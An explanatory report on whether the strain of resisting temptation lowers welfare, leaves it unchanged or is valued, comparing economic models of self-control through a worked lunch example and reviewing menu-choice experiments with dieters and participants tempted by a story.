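# Whether the strain of resisting temptation is a welfare loss or a valued exercise of agency

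## What is the dispute about?

Self-control is the capacity to keep to a goal despite a conflicting desire. Using it is often a struggle, and economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how that struggle affects a person's welfare, or how well her life goes for her. Some treat the struggle as a loss of welfare, some think it makes no difference in itself, and others regard it as something people value.

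*Temptation and Self-Control*, by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), introduces the problem with an example about lunch. In the morning, when she is not hungry, a woman prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but by lunchtime she craves the hamburger. She can protect her plan by picking a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go somewhere that serves both and resist the craving. If she resists, she eats the same meal she would have eaten had the hamburger not been available. The dispute is over whether the struggle left her worse off, better off or neither.

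A *menu* is the set of options from which a person will later choose, such as the contents of a fridge or a phone. *Commitment* means removing a tempting option from the menu in advance. *Successful resistance* means not taking a tempting option that is available, and *strain* is the felt conflict and effort of resisting. Many economists have used "self-control" as another word for commitment, but Gul and Pesendorfer distinguish the two by timing. A person uses commitment when she plans her meal in the morning and self-control when she sits down to eat.

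In the morning the woman ranks three menus. She puts the vegetarian dish alone first, both dishes second and the hamburger alone last. She prefers the menu with both dishes to the hamburger alone because she expects to resist the hamburger. Her preference for the vegetarian dish alone over both dishes is more puzzling, since she expects to eat the same thing either way. Gul and Pesendorfer attribute it to a cost of self-control, for which they give a formula.

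### What ordinary talk runs together

If a friend asks the woman how lunch went, she may say that it was hard but worth it. That answer could cover the strain, the pleasure she gave up, the risk of giving in, how she felt afterwards, or the good the meal will do her later.

The pleasure a woman gives up when she resists a better-tasting hamburger is different from the strain of resisting it. She also misses that pleasure in a vegetarian restaurant, where she has no hamburger to resist. People confuse the two because both the lost pleasure and the strain feel bad and grow with the craving. In *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments*, the psychologists Kotabe, Righetti and Hofmann (2019) asked 111 American adults which emotions they would expect to feel most strongly after giving in to a temptation, such as a cheeseburger during a diet, and after resisting one. Respondents linked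 pleasure and guilt to giving in, and pride and frustration to resisting. The psychologists attribute the frustration to the unfulfilled desire. A woman who would gladly have eaten the hamburger can feel that kind of frustration without any struggle if the kitchen has run out.

The risk of giving in is harder to distinguish from strain, because it can produce the same ranking of menus. Suppose the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to the woman and the hamburger 4, that resisting takes her no effort, and that she gives in one day in five. A menu with both dishes is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 to her, less than the vegetarian dish alone and more than the hamburger alone. She would rank the three menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's woman does, and would pay to remove the hamburger, without feeling any strain. The economist Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu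 choices*, calls this random indulgence. She argues that researchers can distinguish it from strain only if they also know what people expect to choose when tempted.

Economists usually explain giving in to temptation by *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which leads a person to reverse her plans when the moment arrives. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, a survey of the economic theory, describe an experiment in which the economist Casari offered people $100 sooner or $110 later. About 65 per cent chose the $100 when the payments were near and the $110 when both were further off. In the standard models of present bias, a person's welfare depends only on what she consumes, so she wants a hamburger removed from her options only if she expects to eat it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*,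 explain the same reversals differently. In their account, a reward tempts a person when she can have it at once, but her underlying preferences don't change. She may want the hamburger removed even when she is sure she won't eat it.

The feelings that follow the struggle are about it, so they are easily counted as part of it. In *The Experience of Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, the psychologists Andrade and Hoyle (2022) analysed how 132 American online workers described recent episodes in their own words. Where people had held back an impulse, 55 per cent of the emotions they mentioned afterwards were positive, including relief at 16 per cent, and the rest were negative. One participant "really longed for that meal" and was proud of having skipped it. Another, having resisted something tasty and unhealthy, felt both relief and regret.

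The timing of such reports matters. In a further study by Kotabe and colleagues, 128 people forecast their feelings over the hour after resisting a temptation. They expected frustration to fall by about six points on a 100-point scale every ten minutes, and pride to rise by about one. People may forecast badly, but if these forecasts are even roughly right, the woman will report feeling better an hour after she puts down her fork than she does at that moment, and the difference won't reflect how hard it was to resist.

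The meal also improves her health and keeps her on her diet, but she would get the same benefits from the same dish in the vegetarian restaurant. People with a reputation for self-control do tend to do well in life, but some psychologists now doubt that resisting temptation is the reason. *What's So Great About Self-Control?* asks whether someone who reaches a goal of healthy eating is good at controlling her desire for junk food or seldom feels much of one. *The fable of state self-control* (2024) goes further and attributes the benefits of being a self-controlled person to mechanisms other than resisting in the moment. Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, note that desires and goals conflict only some of the time. A student who goes out the night before an exam gives up rest that she needs, but the same evening in a quiet week threatens little and may do her good. So even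 if self-controlled people live better lives, it does not follow that their lives are better because they struggle against temptation.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that pleasure counts for something, that giving in would spoil the woman's plan, or that health is worth having. To hold all of this fixed, imagine two lunches with the same dish, no chance of giving in, the same health afterwards and the same mood by mid-afternoon, only one of which includes a struggle. The dispute is about whether one lunch goes better for her than the other.

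### Loss, neutral or valued

Gul and Pesendorfer answer that the lunch with the struggle is worse. In their model, an option the woman doesn't choose can never raise her utility, and it lowers it whenever it tempts her more than the dish she eats. Removing the hamburger therefore makes her better off, even though she orders the same dish.

On the neutral view, successful resistance leaves the woman exactly as well off as she would have been with no hamburger in sight. The standard models of present bias imply this because, in them, her welfare depends only on what she consumes. Defenders of the view can grant that resisting feels like something. But they deny that the feeling affects her welfare beyond the options she gave up, and they attribute the wish for commitment to the risk of giving in.

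The remaining position is that people value the struggle, or the self-command it takes, and that the woman would miss out on something in the vegetarian restaurant. Ancient ethics contains a partly similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Socrates, Plato and Aristotle each defended a version of the claim that virtue, or the exercise of it, is part of what makes a life good for the person living it. The views differ because a person can exercise virtue without strain, and Aristotle ranked someone with no contrary desires above someone who has to fight them.

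These positions are more compatible than they look, because a person can find a struggle unpleasant and still value the episode as a whole. One could agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that resisting is unpleasant but doubt that removing the hamburger would make the woman better off.

Which answer seems natural depends partly on what one takes welfare to be, and philosophers usually sort the candidates into three families:

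- Hedonism: a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire theories: it consists in the satisfaction of her desires.
- Objective list theories: certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for her, and their value does not come down to pleasure or satisfied desire.

Economists have mostly worked with something like a desire theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason for it. Pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices seem to reveal what people prefer.

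### Why the answer matters

That reliance on choices can miss a difference between people who choose the same thing. Suppose two colleagues at lunch both crave the hamburger but order the vegetarian dish. That morning, one would have paid a dollar to have the hamburger taken off the menu, and the other would have paid nothing. Anyone who sees only their orders will conclude that the lunch went equally well for both.

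People do differ in this way. Toussaert gave 120 participants a tedious task and the chance to read a sensational story while they did it, which would cost them some of their pay. Forty-three of them had the same ranking as the woman in the lunch case. They most preferred to have the story out of reach, then to have the choice, and last to be certain of getting the story. Of those 43, 25 would give up a little money or time to put the story out of reach, and 18 would not. Among those of the 43 who then faced the choice, all but one resisted reading the story.

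The two colleagues' choices do not show which of them suffers from strain. The one who pays may be buying insurance against a bad day rather than relief from strain, and the one who refuses may be suffering. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes a person who would be happier with only an apple within reach than with an apple and candy. She never removes the candy, even when she could do so for free, because removing it would mean admitting that she is too weak to resist. Her choices match those of someone whom candy never bothers. Kőszegi and Rabin argue more generally that choices from a menu do not show how the menu itself affects the chooser, so any conclusion about her welfare rests on an assumption that her choices cannot test.

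Gul and Pesendorfer openly make such an assumption. In their model, as in standard economics, what a person chooses is what makes her better off, and that includes her choice between menus. Someone who prefers to keep the candy around therefore cannot be better off without it. Kőszegi and Rabin think this rules out a real possibility by assumption. Their objection seems right, but anyone who accepts it needs another kind of evidence, such as reports of feelings, and has to defend an interpretation of it.

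The answer affects how public policies should be evaluated. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places, which helps smokers who are trying to quit and would otherwise fail. If strain is a welfare loss, the ban also helps former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway, because it spares them the effort of resisting. An official who estimates the benefit by counting failed attempts to quit would then miss this second group.

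The same problem arises for a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what a person values from her choices, reports and other evidence, and acts on the result. Suppose such a system plans the woman's lunches. If strain is a loss, the system has a reason to steer her away from places that serve hamburgers, even if she never gives in. If strain is neutral, it has that reason only when she is likely to give in. If she values resisting the craving, steering her away deprives her of the chance to do so. A long record of vegetarian lunches is compatible with all three possibilities.

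## How do economic models score successful resistance?

Economists who model temptation usually give each menu a number for how well off a person is if she has to choose from it. The models can be compared using one example, a woman whose possible lunches are a vegetarian salad and a burger. Each dish has two values. *Commitment utility*, u, is how good a dish is for her when nothing else is available to tempt her. It is 10 for the salad and 4 for the burger. *Temptation utility*, v, is how strongly a dish tempts her when she chooses. It is 0 for the salad and 3 for the burger.

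If the salad is the only dish on offer, she scores 10 in every model discussed here. Her score for eating the salad when both dishes are on the menu ranges from 5.5 to 11.5, depending on the model.

### A cost equal to the gap in temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer use this formula:

score of a menu = (highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu)

The first term also determines what she eats, because in their model she takes the dish with the highest total of u and v. The salad totals 10 + 0 = 10 and the burger 4 + 3 = 7, so she eats the salad. The second term subtracts the pull of the most tempting dish, whether or not she eats it. Here the burger's pull is 3, so the menu scores 10 − 3 = 7. On a menu with one dish the v terms cancel, so the salad alone scores 10 and the burger alone 4.

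The same sum can be written more intuitively as the commitment utility of what she eats minus a *self-control cost*. That cost is the temptation utility of the most tempting dish minus that of the dish she chose. If she eats the salad when a burger is also available, her self-control cost is 3 − 0 = 3, which is half of the 6 extra units the salad was worth to her over the burger.

A stronger craving lowers the score only up to a point. If the burger's pull were 5, she would still resist and would score 5. If it were 8, the burger would total 12 against the salad's 10, and she would eat it. She would then have no self-control cost, because she chose the most tempting dish, and would score 4, just as if the burger had been the only dish. So strain can never lower her score by more than the 6 points she gains by resisting, because she gives in once the pull exceeds 6. But it can come close.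 At a pull of 5.9, she keeps to her diet and scores 4.1, barely more than the 4 she would score by giving in.

An older model, published by the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, has no self-control. At lunchtime the person takes whatever tempts her most, and in the morning she judges the result by u. Lipman and Pesendorfer show that Gul and Pesendorfer's model approaches Strotz's as one multiplies v by larger and larger numbers. On the lunch values, the woman in Strotz's model eats the burger and scores 4. The usual models of present bias developed from his, which is why they leave out strain. In them, a woman who eats the salad must have wanted it more than the burger when she ordered.

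Whether a model counts resistance as a cost matters even when people behave in the same way. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) compare two savers, one with present bias and one who incurs a self-control cost when she saves. For some parameter values, the two spend and save identically. A government then takes a small part of their wages and returns it in old age without interest. Both still save something on their own, so the scheme does not force either to save more than she would choose to. The saver with present bias loses some interest and gains nothing. The other can be better off if interest rates are low, because she has less money within reach to tempt her.

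The formula rests on an axiom that Gul and Pesendorfer call *Set Betweenness*: combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. The lunch satisfies it, since 7 lies between 10 and 4. They derive the axiom from two assumptions, that an unchosen dish can never raise her utility and that only the most tempting dish on the menu can lower it. So adding a burger she won't eat cannot improve the salad-only menu, and adding a salad cannot make the burger-only menu worse, because she could still eat the burger and the strongest temptation would be the same.

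The assumption that only the most tempting dish matters is strong. Adding a plate of chips with a pull of 2 to the menu with the burger leaves the score at 7. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a dieter who would rather face broccoli and chocolate than broccoli and potato chips, and who likes a menu with all three least. These preferences seem natural, but they violate Set Betweenness because the full menu is worse than both of its parts. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might accumulate in this way or strike at random, but they set such cases aside to keep their model close to standard theory.

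### Costs that rise faster than the temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, each extra unit of temptation costs as much to resist as the one before. Other economists think that self-control gets harder the more of it a person has to use. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, picture a person as a far-sighted self and a series of impulsive ones, whom the far-sighted self can overrule at a cost. Their set-up allows that cost to climb ever more steeply. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, work out which axioms a person's choices between menus must satisfy for the cost to have that shape. Their formula is:

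score of a menu = highest value of u − φ(gap)

The gap is again the difference in temptation, and φ starts at zero and gets steeper as the gap grows. If φ is half the square of the gap, resisting the burger lowers the woman's score by ½ × 3² = 4.5, to 5.5. She still eats the salad, because the burger would give her only 4.

With this particular curve, resisting a weak pull lowers the woman's score less than in the other model. A pull of 1 lowers it by 0.5 instead of 1. The two models agree at a pull of 2, and the curve lowers her score more only beyond that. She also gives in to a weaker pull, about 3.5 instead of 6. The curve is only an illustration, and a flatter one could put her score for this lunch above 7.

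What she eats can change too. Suppose the menu also has a small burger, with a commitment utility of 8 and a pull of 1. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model she ignores it, eats the salad and still scores 7. With the curved cost, the salad would leave her with 5.5, but the small burger's pull is only 2 units below that of the strongest temptation, and eating it leaves her with 8 − 2 = 6. So she eats the small burger. If the full-sized burger is then removed, she goes back to the salad, which now scores 9.5. Her choice between the salad and the small burger therefore depends on a third dish that she doesn't eat, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic consistency rule in economics. Noor and Takeoka think that people struggling with temptation may well break this rule. The example also complicates the scoring of resistance, because a partial lapse can leave her better off than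 holding out.

Noor and Takeoka keep Set Betweenness but drop another of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, *Independence*. Roughly, it requires that mixing two menus with the same third menu, in the same proportions, doesn't change how the two are ranked. Suppose that if she orders the burger, the kitchen tosses a coin and brings her a salad instead if it lands heads. This gamble has half the burger's pull, 1.5. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, turning it down lowers her score by 1.5 to 8.5, halfway between 7 and 10. With the curved cost, turning it down lowers her score by only about 1.1 to about 8.9, well above 7.75, the halfway point between 5.5 and 10, because halving the temptation removes three-quarters of the cost.

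There is some indirect evidence for this pattern. In a well-known finding, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Standard theory cannot explain both choices, because the second only divides the chances in the first by four. Noor and Takeoka's model can explain them if certainty tempts people. In this account, people cannot resist a sure $3,000 but can resist a small chance of it. Noor and Takeoka add that further experiments would have to show that rising costs are the real explanation.

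A different model by the same economists, which Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, multiplies the gap by a factor that grows with the strongest temptation on the menu. In this model, a large dessert creates a wider gap than a small one and also stirs a general desire for something sweet, which makes every act of restraint harder. If the factor is half the strongest temptation, the lunch again comes to 5.5.

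### Willpower as a limited stock

In each of these models, the woman loses utility by resisting even when she succeeds easily. *Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) replaces this loss with a limit. She can choose a dish only if the gap in temptation between it and the most tempting dish is no bigger than her stock of willpower. Among the dishes she can choose, she takes the one with the highest commitment utility. The salad requires 3 units of willpower, so she eats it if she has 3 or more and eats the burger if she has 2.

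Masatlioglu and colleagues rank single options and predict what people choose from a menu, but they do not score menus, so any score has to be inferred. They show that their willpower limit is an extreme case of a rising penalty, which is zero while the gap is within the stock of willpower and infinite beyond it. With that penalty in Noor and Takeoka's formula, the woman who has enough willpower scores 10, as the neutral view of strain implies, and the woman without enough scores 4.

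A dish she doesn't choose can still harm her, though, by changing what she does choose. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a customer who plans to rent an economy car. The economy, mid-size and luxury cars have pulls of 0, 2 and 4, and her willpower is 3. Offered the first two, she takes the economy car as planned. If the clerk also offers the luxury car, choosing the economy car would take 4 units of willpower, more than she has, so she settles for the mid-size, which takes only 2. A company that understands this can profit by offering a tempting upgrade that neither it nor the customer expects her to take.

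The score of 10 also covers only lunch. Suppose the woman starts the day with 4 units of willpower and choosing the salad uses up 3 of them. If a dessert at dinner takes 2 to resist, she will eat it. Resisting the burger would then have made her worse off at dinner. Someone could accept that and still hold that the strain itself does not reduce her welfare.

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether willpower limits what they can resist or resisting lowers their welfare. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a person with no willpower, whose temptation utility equals u + v, makes the same choices as the person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. In the lunch case, the woman without willpower feels a pull of 10 from the salad and 7 from the burger. She eats the salad because she craves it more, and scores 10 without any struggle. The woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's model orders the same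 salad from the same menu but scores 7.

### When resisting adds value

The easiest way to let resistance raise the score is to add pride to Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. If each unit of temptation that the woman resists subtracts 1 for strain, as before, but also adds 1.5 for pride, then resisting 3 units gives her a score of 10 − 3 + 4.5 = 11.5. If each unit added only 1 for pride, the strain and the pride would cancel out and she would score 10. If it added 0.5, she would score 8.5. The formula can therefore produce a gain, no change or a loss, depending on how much pride people feel, which has to be measured.

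A score of 11.5 violates Set Betweenness because it ranks the menu with both dishes above the salad alone, which is the better of the two single-dish menus. The woman would pay to have a burger added to the menu even though she would not order it.

This simple version of pride can lead her to turn down a dish she has no reason to resist. Suppose the restaurant adds a stew that is both better for her than the salad, with a commitment utility of 11, and more tempting than the burger, with a pull of 4. If she turns it down, she resists 4 units of temptation, for a net gain of 2. Eating the salad would then give her 12, compared with 11 for the stew, so she chooses the salad for the satisfaction of resisting the stew. A plausible account of pride has to distinguish temptations that are worth resisting from those that are not.

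Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, models people as caring about what they willingly give up as well as what they get. One of Ji's examples is an investor looking for a business partner who cares about money. A candidate who took $10 when the alternative was nothing looks better than one who took $20 when $30 was on offer, even though the second got more, so judging a choice requires knowing the alternatives.

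Ji's formula for the value of an act of choosing is:

value of choosing x from a menu = i(x) − i(reference option)

Here i stands for *ideal value*, which measures how good it is to be someone who prefers a given option. Ji writes it as v, but ideal value is unrelated to cravings, so this report uses i to avoid confusion with temptation utility. The reference option is the one that would make choosing exactly as good as having no choice. When there is only one dish, that dish is the reference, so the act of choosing is worth zero. A person who also cares about what she eats adds the value of choosing to the dish's commitment utility.

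If the salad has an ideal value of 1.5 and the burger 0, the score of the woman who eats the salad depends on the reference option. At one extreme, which Ji calls pure paternalism, the reference is the best option on the menu, so a person can feel guilty for falling short of it but can never exceed it. The woman then scores 10 + 0 = 10. At the other extreme, which Ji calls pure libertarianism, the reference is the worst option, and anything better is a source of pride. She then scores 10 + 1.5 = 11.5. If the reference is midway between the two, she scores 10.75.

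Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a paternalistic case of Ji's, with temptation utility in place of ideal value. The burger is then the reference, and choosing the salad is worth 0 − 3 = −3, which again gives a total of 7. The algebra works, but the interpretation is strained because a craving takes the place of an ideal.

In the version that Ji favours, the reference depends on what people expect the chooser to do. An alcoholic can feel pride in choosing coffee over wine, but not in choosing filtered water over tap water, because addiction gives him no reason to want the tap water. When the temptation is moderate and people expect the chooser to resist it, the value of resisting equals the gap in temptation between the chosen option and the most tempting one. This is the same amount as Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control cost, but counted as a gain. The gain stops growing once the temptation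 is strong enough that people expect the chooser to give in. In the lunch example, it reaches its maximum of 1.5, so she again scores 11.5.

Suppose that in this version the stew has an ideal value of 2, the highest on the menu. Refusing it would be a mistake and no cause for pride, so she eats it and scores 11. That is less than the 11.5 she would have scored by choosing the salad over the burger, so she would have been better off if the restaurant had never offered the stew. Ji welcomes this result and proposes to test it with people dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Someone who is proud of an equal split might prefer not to have an option that gives both people slightly more, because taking it would show nothing about their character. If people remove such options, that would be good evidence that they value the act of choosing, but if nobody does, pride may be too weak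 to outweigh even small material gains.

Economists had already reasoned this way about generosity. Evren and Minardi (2017), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to Be Selfish*, model a donor who wants the selfish option available even though she plans to give, because a gift she could not have withheld gives her less satisfaction. The selfish option corresponds to the burger, which Gul and Pesendorfer's woman would prefer not to have available.

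Resistance can also bring later benefits. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, start from the fact that people remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted. A person therefore judges her own willpower by her record. One lapse can persuade her that she is weak and that further effort is pointless, while a success gives her a reason to keep going. Suppose the woman faces the same menu at three more lunches, where she will score 7 if she resists and 4 if she gives in. If today's success raises her chance of resisting at each of them by 50 percentage points, it adds 3 × 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 to her expected score. Today's score is 7 after subtracting 3 for the strain of resisting, so the total is again 11.5.

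This figure differs from the one that pride produces because she takes no satisfaction in the struggle, and today's lunch still scores 7. The rest comes from meals she has yet to eat, and it would disappear if she were already certain of her willpower. Eating in a vegetarian restaurant would spare her the strain but teach her nothing about herself, and Bénabou and Tirole find that outside constraints can weaken self-control in this way. They also find that people who want to protect a good record can follow rules so rigid that they become misers or workaholics.

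### Is the cost a finding or an assumption?

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus satisfies their four axioms if and only if their formula can reproduce it. This does not prove that resisting temptation is costly, because the formula with pride in it also satisfies three of the axioms, including Independence, and fails only Set Betweenness. Set Betweenness is therefore the axiom that makes resistance a cost and never a benefit. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that they "assume that temptation is utility decreasing" and that they "interpret" the gap in temptation as the cost of self-control. Lipman and Pesendorfer make a stronger claim in their survey, that a person's choices reveal the cost.

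Once one grants the axiom, choices do show how large the cost is. A score of 7 means that the woman is indifferent between a lunch where both dishes are available and she resists the burger, and a lunch where she has no choice and a coin toss decides which dish she gets, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. With a score of 5.5, she would be indifferent between resisting the burger and having a one in four chance of the salad, with the burger otherwise. With a score of 11.5, she would rather resist the burger than have a lunch where the salad is the only dish. These are claims about what she would choose in the morning, so an experimenter could check them.

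Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms describe how a woman ranks lunch menus in the morning. They don't mention effort, conflict or discomfort, so they don't describe what she feels at lunch. A woman who dislikes the smell of burgers might rank the menus the same way as one who struggles to resist them, and so might one who resists without effort but sometimes gives in. Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control when they wrote their 2002 paper. They also didn't think they needed evidence about feelings to discuss welfare, because they believed that her choice in the morning, before the craving starts, already shows how the temptation will affect her.

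A real advantage of that approach is that people's choices can prove it wrong. If the model implies that smokers would benefit from a higher cigarette tax and smokers vote against the tax, Gul and Pesendorfer count the vote as evidence against the model. They object to rival accounts on which the tax would be an improvement regardless of the vote. By the same standard, if a person deliberately keeps a burger on the menu and doesn't eat it, that choice is evidence against Set Betweenness.

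So the cost of self-control is a conclusion about people who satisfy the axioms, and whether a given person does is an open question. Even if she does, it takes a further step to equate the 3 points she loses with the strain she feels. The table gives her score for the lunch in each model when both dishes are on the menu. A menu with only the salad scores 10 in every model.

| Model | What she eats | Score | Fits Set Betweenness here? |
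|---|---|---|---|
| Cost equal to the gap in temptation | Salad | 10 − 3 = 7 | Yes |
| No self-control (Strotz) | Burger | 4 | Yes |
| Cost of half the squared gap | Salad | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | Yes |
| Willpower stock of 3 or more | Salad | 10 | Yes |
| Willpower stock below 3 | Burger | 4 | Yes |
| Act of choosing, judged against the best dish | Salad | 10 + 0 = 10 | Yes |
| Act of choosing, judged against the worst dish | Salad | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | No |
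| Strain of 1 and pride of 1.5 per unit resisted | Salad | 10 − 3 + 4.5 = 11.5 | No |
| Resistance as evidence of willpower, with three later lunches | Salad | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 | No |

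## Do people's choices show that resisting has a cost?

A woman who pays in the morning to have the burger taken off the menu may want to avoid the strain of resisting it or the risk of giving in, and an observer cannot tell which from her choices between menus. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, proved that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a person who feels no strain when resisting but sometimes gives in.

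### One ranking, two explanations

Suppose that the woman never exerts self-control at lunch, but that the strength of her cravings varies from day to day. Each day she takes the dish with the higher value of v + Au, where v is the dish's pull, u is how good it is for her, and A is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when her cravings are stronger. At the moment of choice the salad is worth 10A to her and the burger 3 + 4A, so she eats the burger whenever A is below 0.5. If every value of A is equally likely, she eats it on half of all days, and in the morning the menu is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The menu is also worth 7 to the woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, who eats the salad every day and loses 3 points to strain.

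The match doesn't depend on these numbers. With two dishes, her chance of giving in is the gap in temptation divided by the gap in commitment utility, here 3 ÷ 6. Each time she gives in, she loses the whole gap in commitment utility, so her expected loss is 3, the same as the self-control cost. For longer menus, Dekel and Lipman consider the highest value of v + Au on the menu. As A rises, that value increases at a rate equal to the commitment utility of the dish she would take. The average of this rate over all values of A is therefore the commitment utility she can expect from lunch. This average equals the highest u + v on the menu minus the highest v, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

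A score of 7 also fits cases in between. The woman might have no craving on half of all days and a craving with a pull of 6 on the other half. Resisting that craving uses up everything she gains by eating the salad, so her average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 again. Dekel and Lipman show that even if the cost rises with the strongest temptation on the menu, a person without self-control costs could rank menus the same way, provided that more tempting menus make low values of A more likely.

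An observer who sees only what she eats can't tell the two accounts apart either, because both can predict the same meals. But seeing both what she eats and how she values the menu can distinguish them. If the woman eats the salad every day and still values the menu at 7, fear of giving in doesn't explain the missing 3 points, since someone who always resists without strain would value it at 10. Dekel and Lipman prove more generally that if two people agree about each dish on its own and behave alike at lunch, the one who finds resisting a strain will want commitment more. An experimenter therefore has to offer people the chance to remove a temptation, leave it in front of some of them anyway, and watch what they do.

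### Dieters who paid to have food taken away

In *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, Raio and Glimcher (2021) tried this with hungry dieters. Each dieter rated a series of foods so that the experimenters could choose one she found very tempting and one she didn't. She then received $10 and stated the most she would pay to avoid having the tempting food in front of her for half an hour. Each bid had a 2 per cent chance of going to an auction designed to reward honest bids. If she won, the experimenters replaced the tempting food with the other one. Otherwise they brought the tempting food into the room, and she kept bidding every few minutes for half an hour. In most cases no bid went to auction, and she spent another half-hour with the food but could no longer bid.

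The 32 dieters in the first study bid $1.57 on average. They bid about as much before they saw the food as afterwards, and their bids didn't rise over the half-hour, so there was no sign that resisting became harder with time. Raio and Glimcher then tested three new groups. They told one group that anyone who ate the food would lose a $15 bonus. They put another under stress by having its members hold their forearms in ice water for three minutes. The third group faced both the stress and the penalty.

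| Group | Dieters | Average bid | Ate the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no stress | 32 | $1.57 | 22% |
| $15 penalty | 34 | $2.85 | None |
| Stress | 31 | $3.38 | 23% |
| Stress and $15 penalty | 31 | $2.74 | None |

Raio and Glimcher call the most someone will pay to have a tempting food removed her subjective cost of self-control. But she may also be paying to avoid the risk of giving in. More than a fifth of the dieters who faced no penalty for eating the food ate it. A dieter who expected a 22 per cent chance of eating it, and who would give about $7 to avoid a lapse, would bid roughly $1.57 even if resisting took no effort.

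The effect of the penalty makes fear of giving in a more plausible explanation. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the penalty shouldn't raise the bids of dieters who would have resisted anyway, because a fine doesn't make a brownie more tempting. It should raise only the bids of those who would otherwise have eaten the food, because they now have to struggle. If they were again about 22 per cent of the group, each would have had to bid nearly $6 more to lift the average by $1.28. Fear explains the rise more easily, since a one-in-twelve chance of losing $15 is worth about $1.28. Dieters may well have had a fear of that size, though it would have been exaggerated, since none of the 65 in the two penalty groups ate the food.

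The effect of stress suggests the opposite. Stressed dieters bid more than twice as much as the first group but ate the food at almost the same rate, with about seven people in each group eating it. If stress had raised their bids by making them more likely to give in, more of them should have eaten the food. But groups of this size could hide a moderate difference, and stress may have affected the dieters' confidence that they could resist more than their behaviour. Stress also didn't raise bids any further in the group that faced the penalty. Raio and Glimcher suspect that the ice water failed to stress that group, because it didn't raise their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

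The other findings fit both accounts. In the groups without a penalty, the dieters who ate the food had bid more than those who didn't. Both accounts would predict this if a stronger craving is harder to resist and more likely to lead to eating. Those who had been on a diet for longer bid less. In a fifth study, dieters bid to avoid foods of three levels of temptation for between one minute and an hour. They offered $1.16 on average for the least tempting food, $2.99 for the middle one and $4.96 for the most tempting, and more for longer periods. Jiang, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying the Subjective Cost of Exerting Self-Control*, again found that bids rose with temptation, in 60 new dieters and in 25 more who bid inside a brain scanner. A stronger temptation increases both the strain and the risk of giving in, so these results don't show which one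 the dieters were bidding to avoid. Part of each bid may also have little to do with temptation, since dieters offered $1.16 even for the least tempting food.

The bids were also limited to between $0 and $10, so a dieter could offer to pay to have the food removed but not to keep it there. If a dieter welcomed the test, she could bid no lower than $0. The method can therefore measure how large a cost is, but it would record any benefit as zero.

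### People who expected to resist

Toussaert designed her experiment to deal with fear of giving in. Participants did a tedious task, watching a four-digit number that changed every second for up to an hour. They were prompted five times to enter the latest number and earned $2 for each correct entry. Anyone who read a story during the task gave up the payment for one prompt. The story was hard to ignore because everyone had just written down the strangest thing that had ever happened to them, and this was the account an assistant had picked as the most entertaining. Participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and the choice of whether to read it. Half the time they then received the choice regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could watch people face a temptation they had wanted removed.

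She also asked participants how likely they were to read the story, and paid them $2 if they correctly guessed whether another participant with the same ranking would read it. She didn't pay them for predicting their own behaviour because that would have given them a reason to make the prediction come true.

At first, 43 people, or 36 per cent, ranked the menus in the same order as the woman in the lunch case. To check that these preferences were real, Toussaert let participants give up to 50 cents or do up to ten extra minutes of work to get a higher-ranked menu. When she reclassified everyone by what they would give or do, the group fell to 28, or 23 per cent. If people had ranked the menus at random, about 8 per cent would have been in the group. Only three participants ranked the menus like someone who is sure to give in, which is how standard models of present bias predict that people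 who want commitment will rank them.

Only one of the 43 guessed that a similar person would read the story. When asked about themselves, 28 said they were very unlikely to read it and 12 said quite unlikely. Of the 27 who then faced the choice, one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who had the choice. Those who were less sure of resisting paid 13 cents on average and those who were confident paid 15, whereas the less sure should have paid more if fear of giving in were behind the wish for commitment. Curiosity made a larger difference. People who were at least somewhat interested in the story paid 20 cents to have it removed, and the rest paid 7. After Toussaert adjusted for how likely people thought they were to read it, the effect of curiosity grew stronger, and more confident people tended to pay more.

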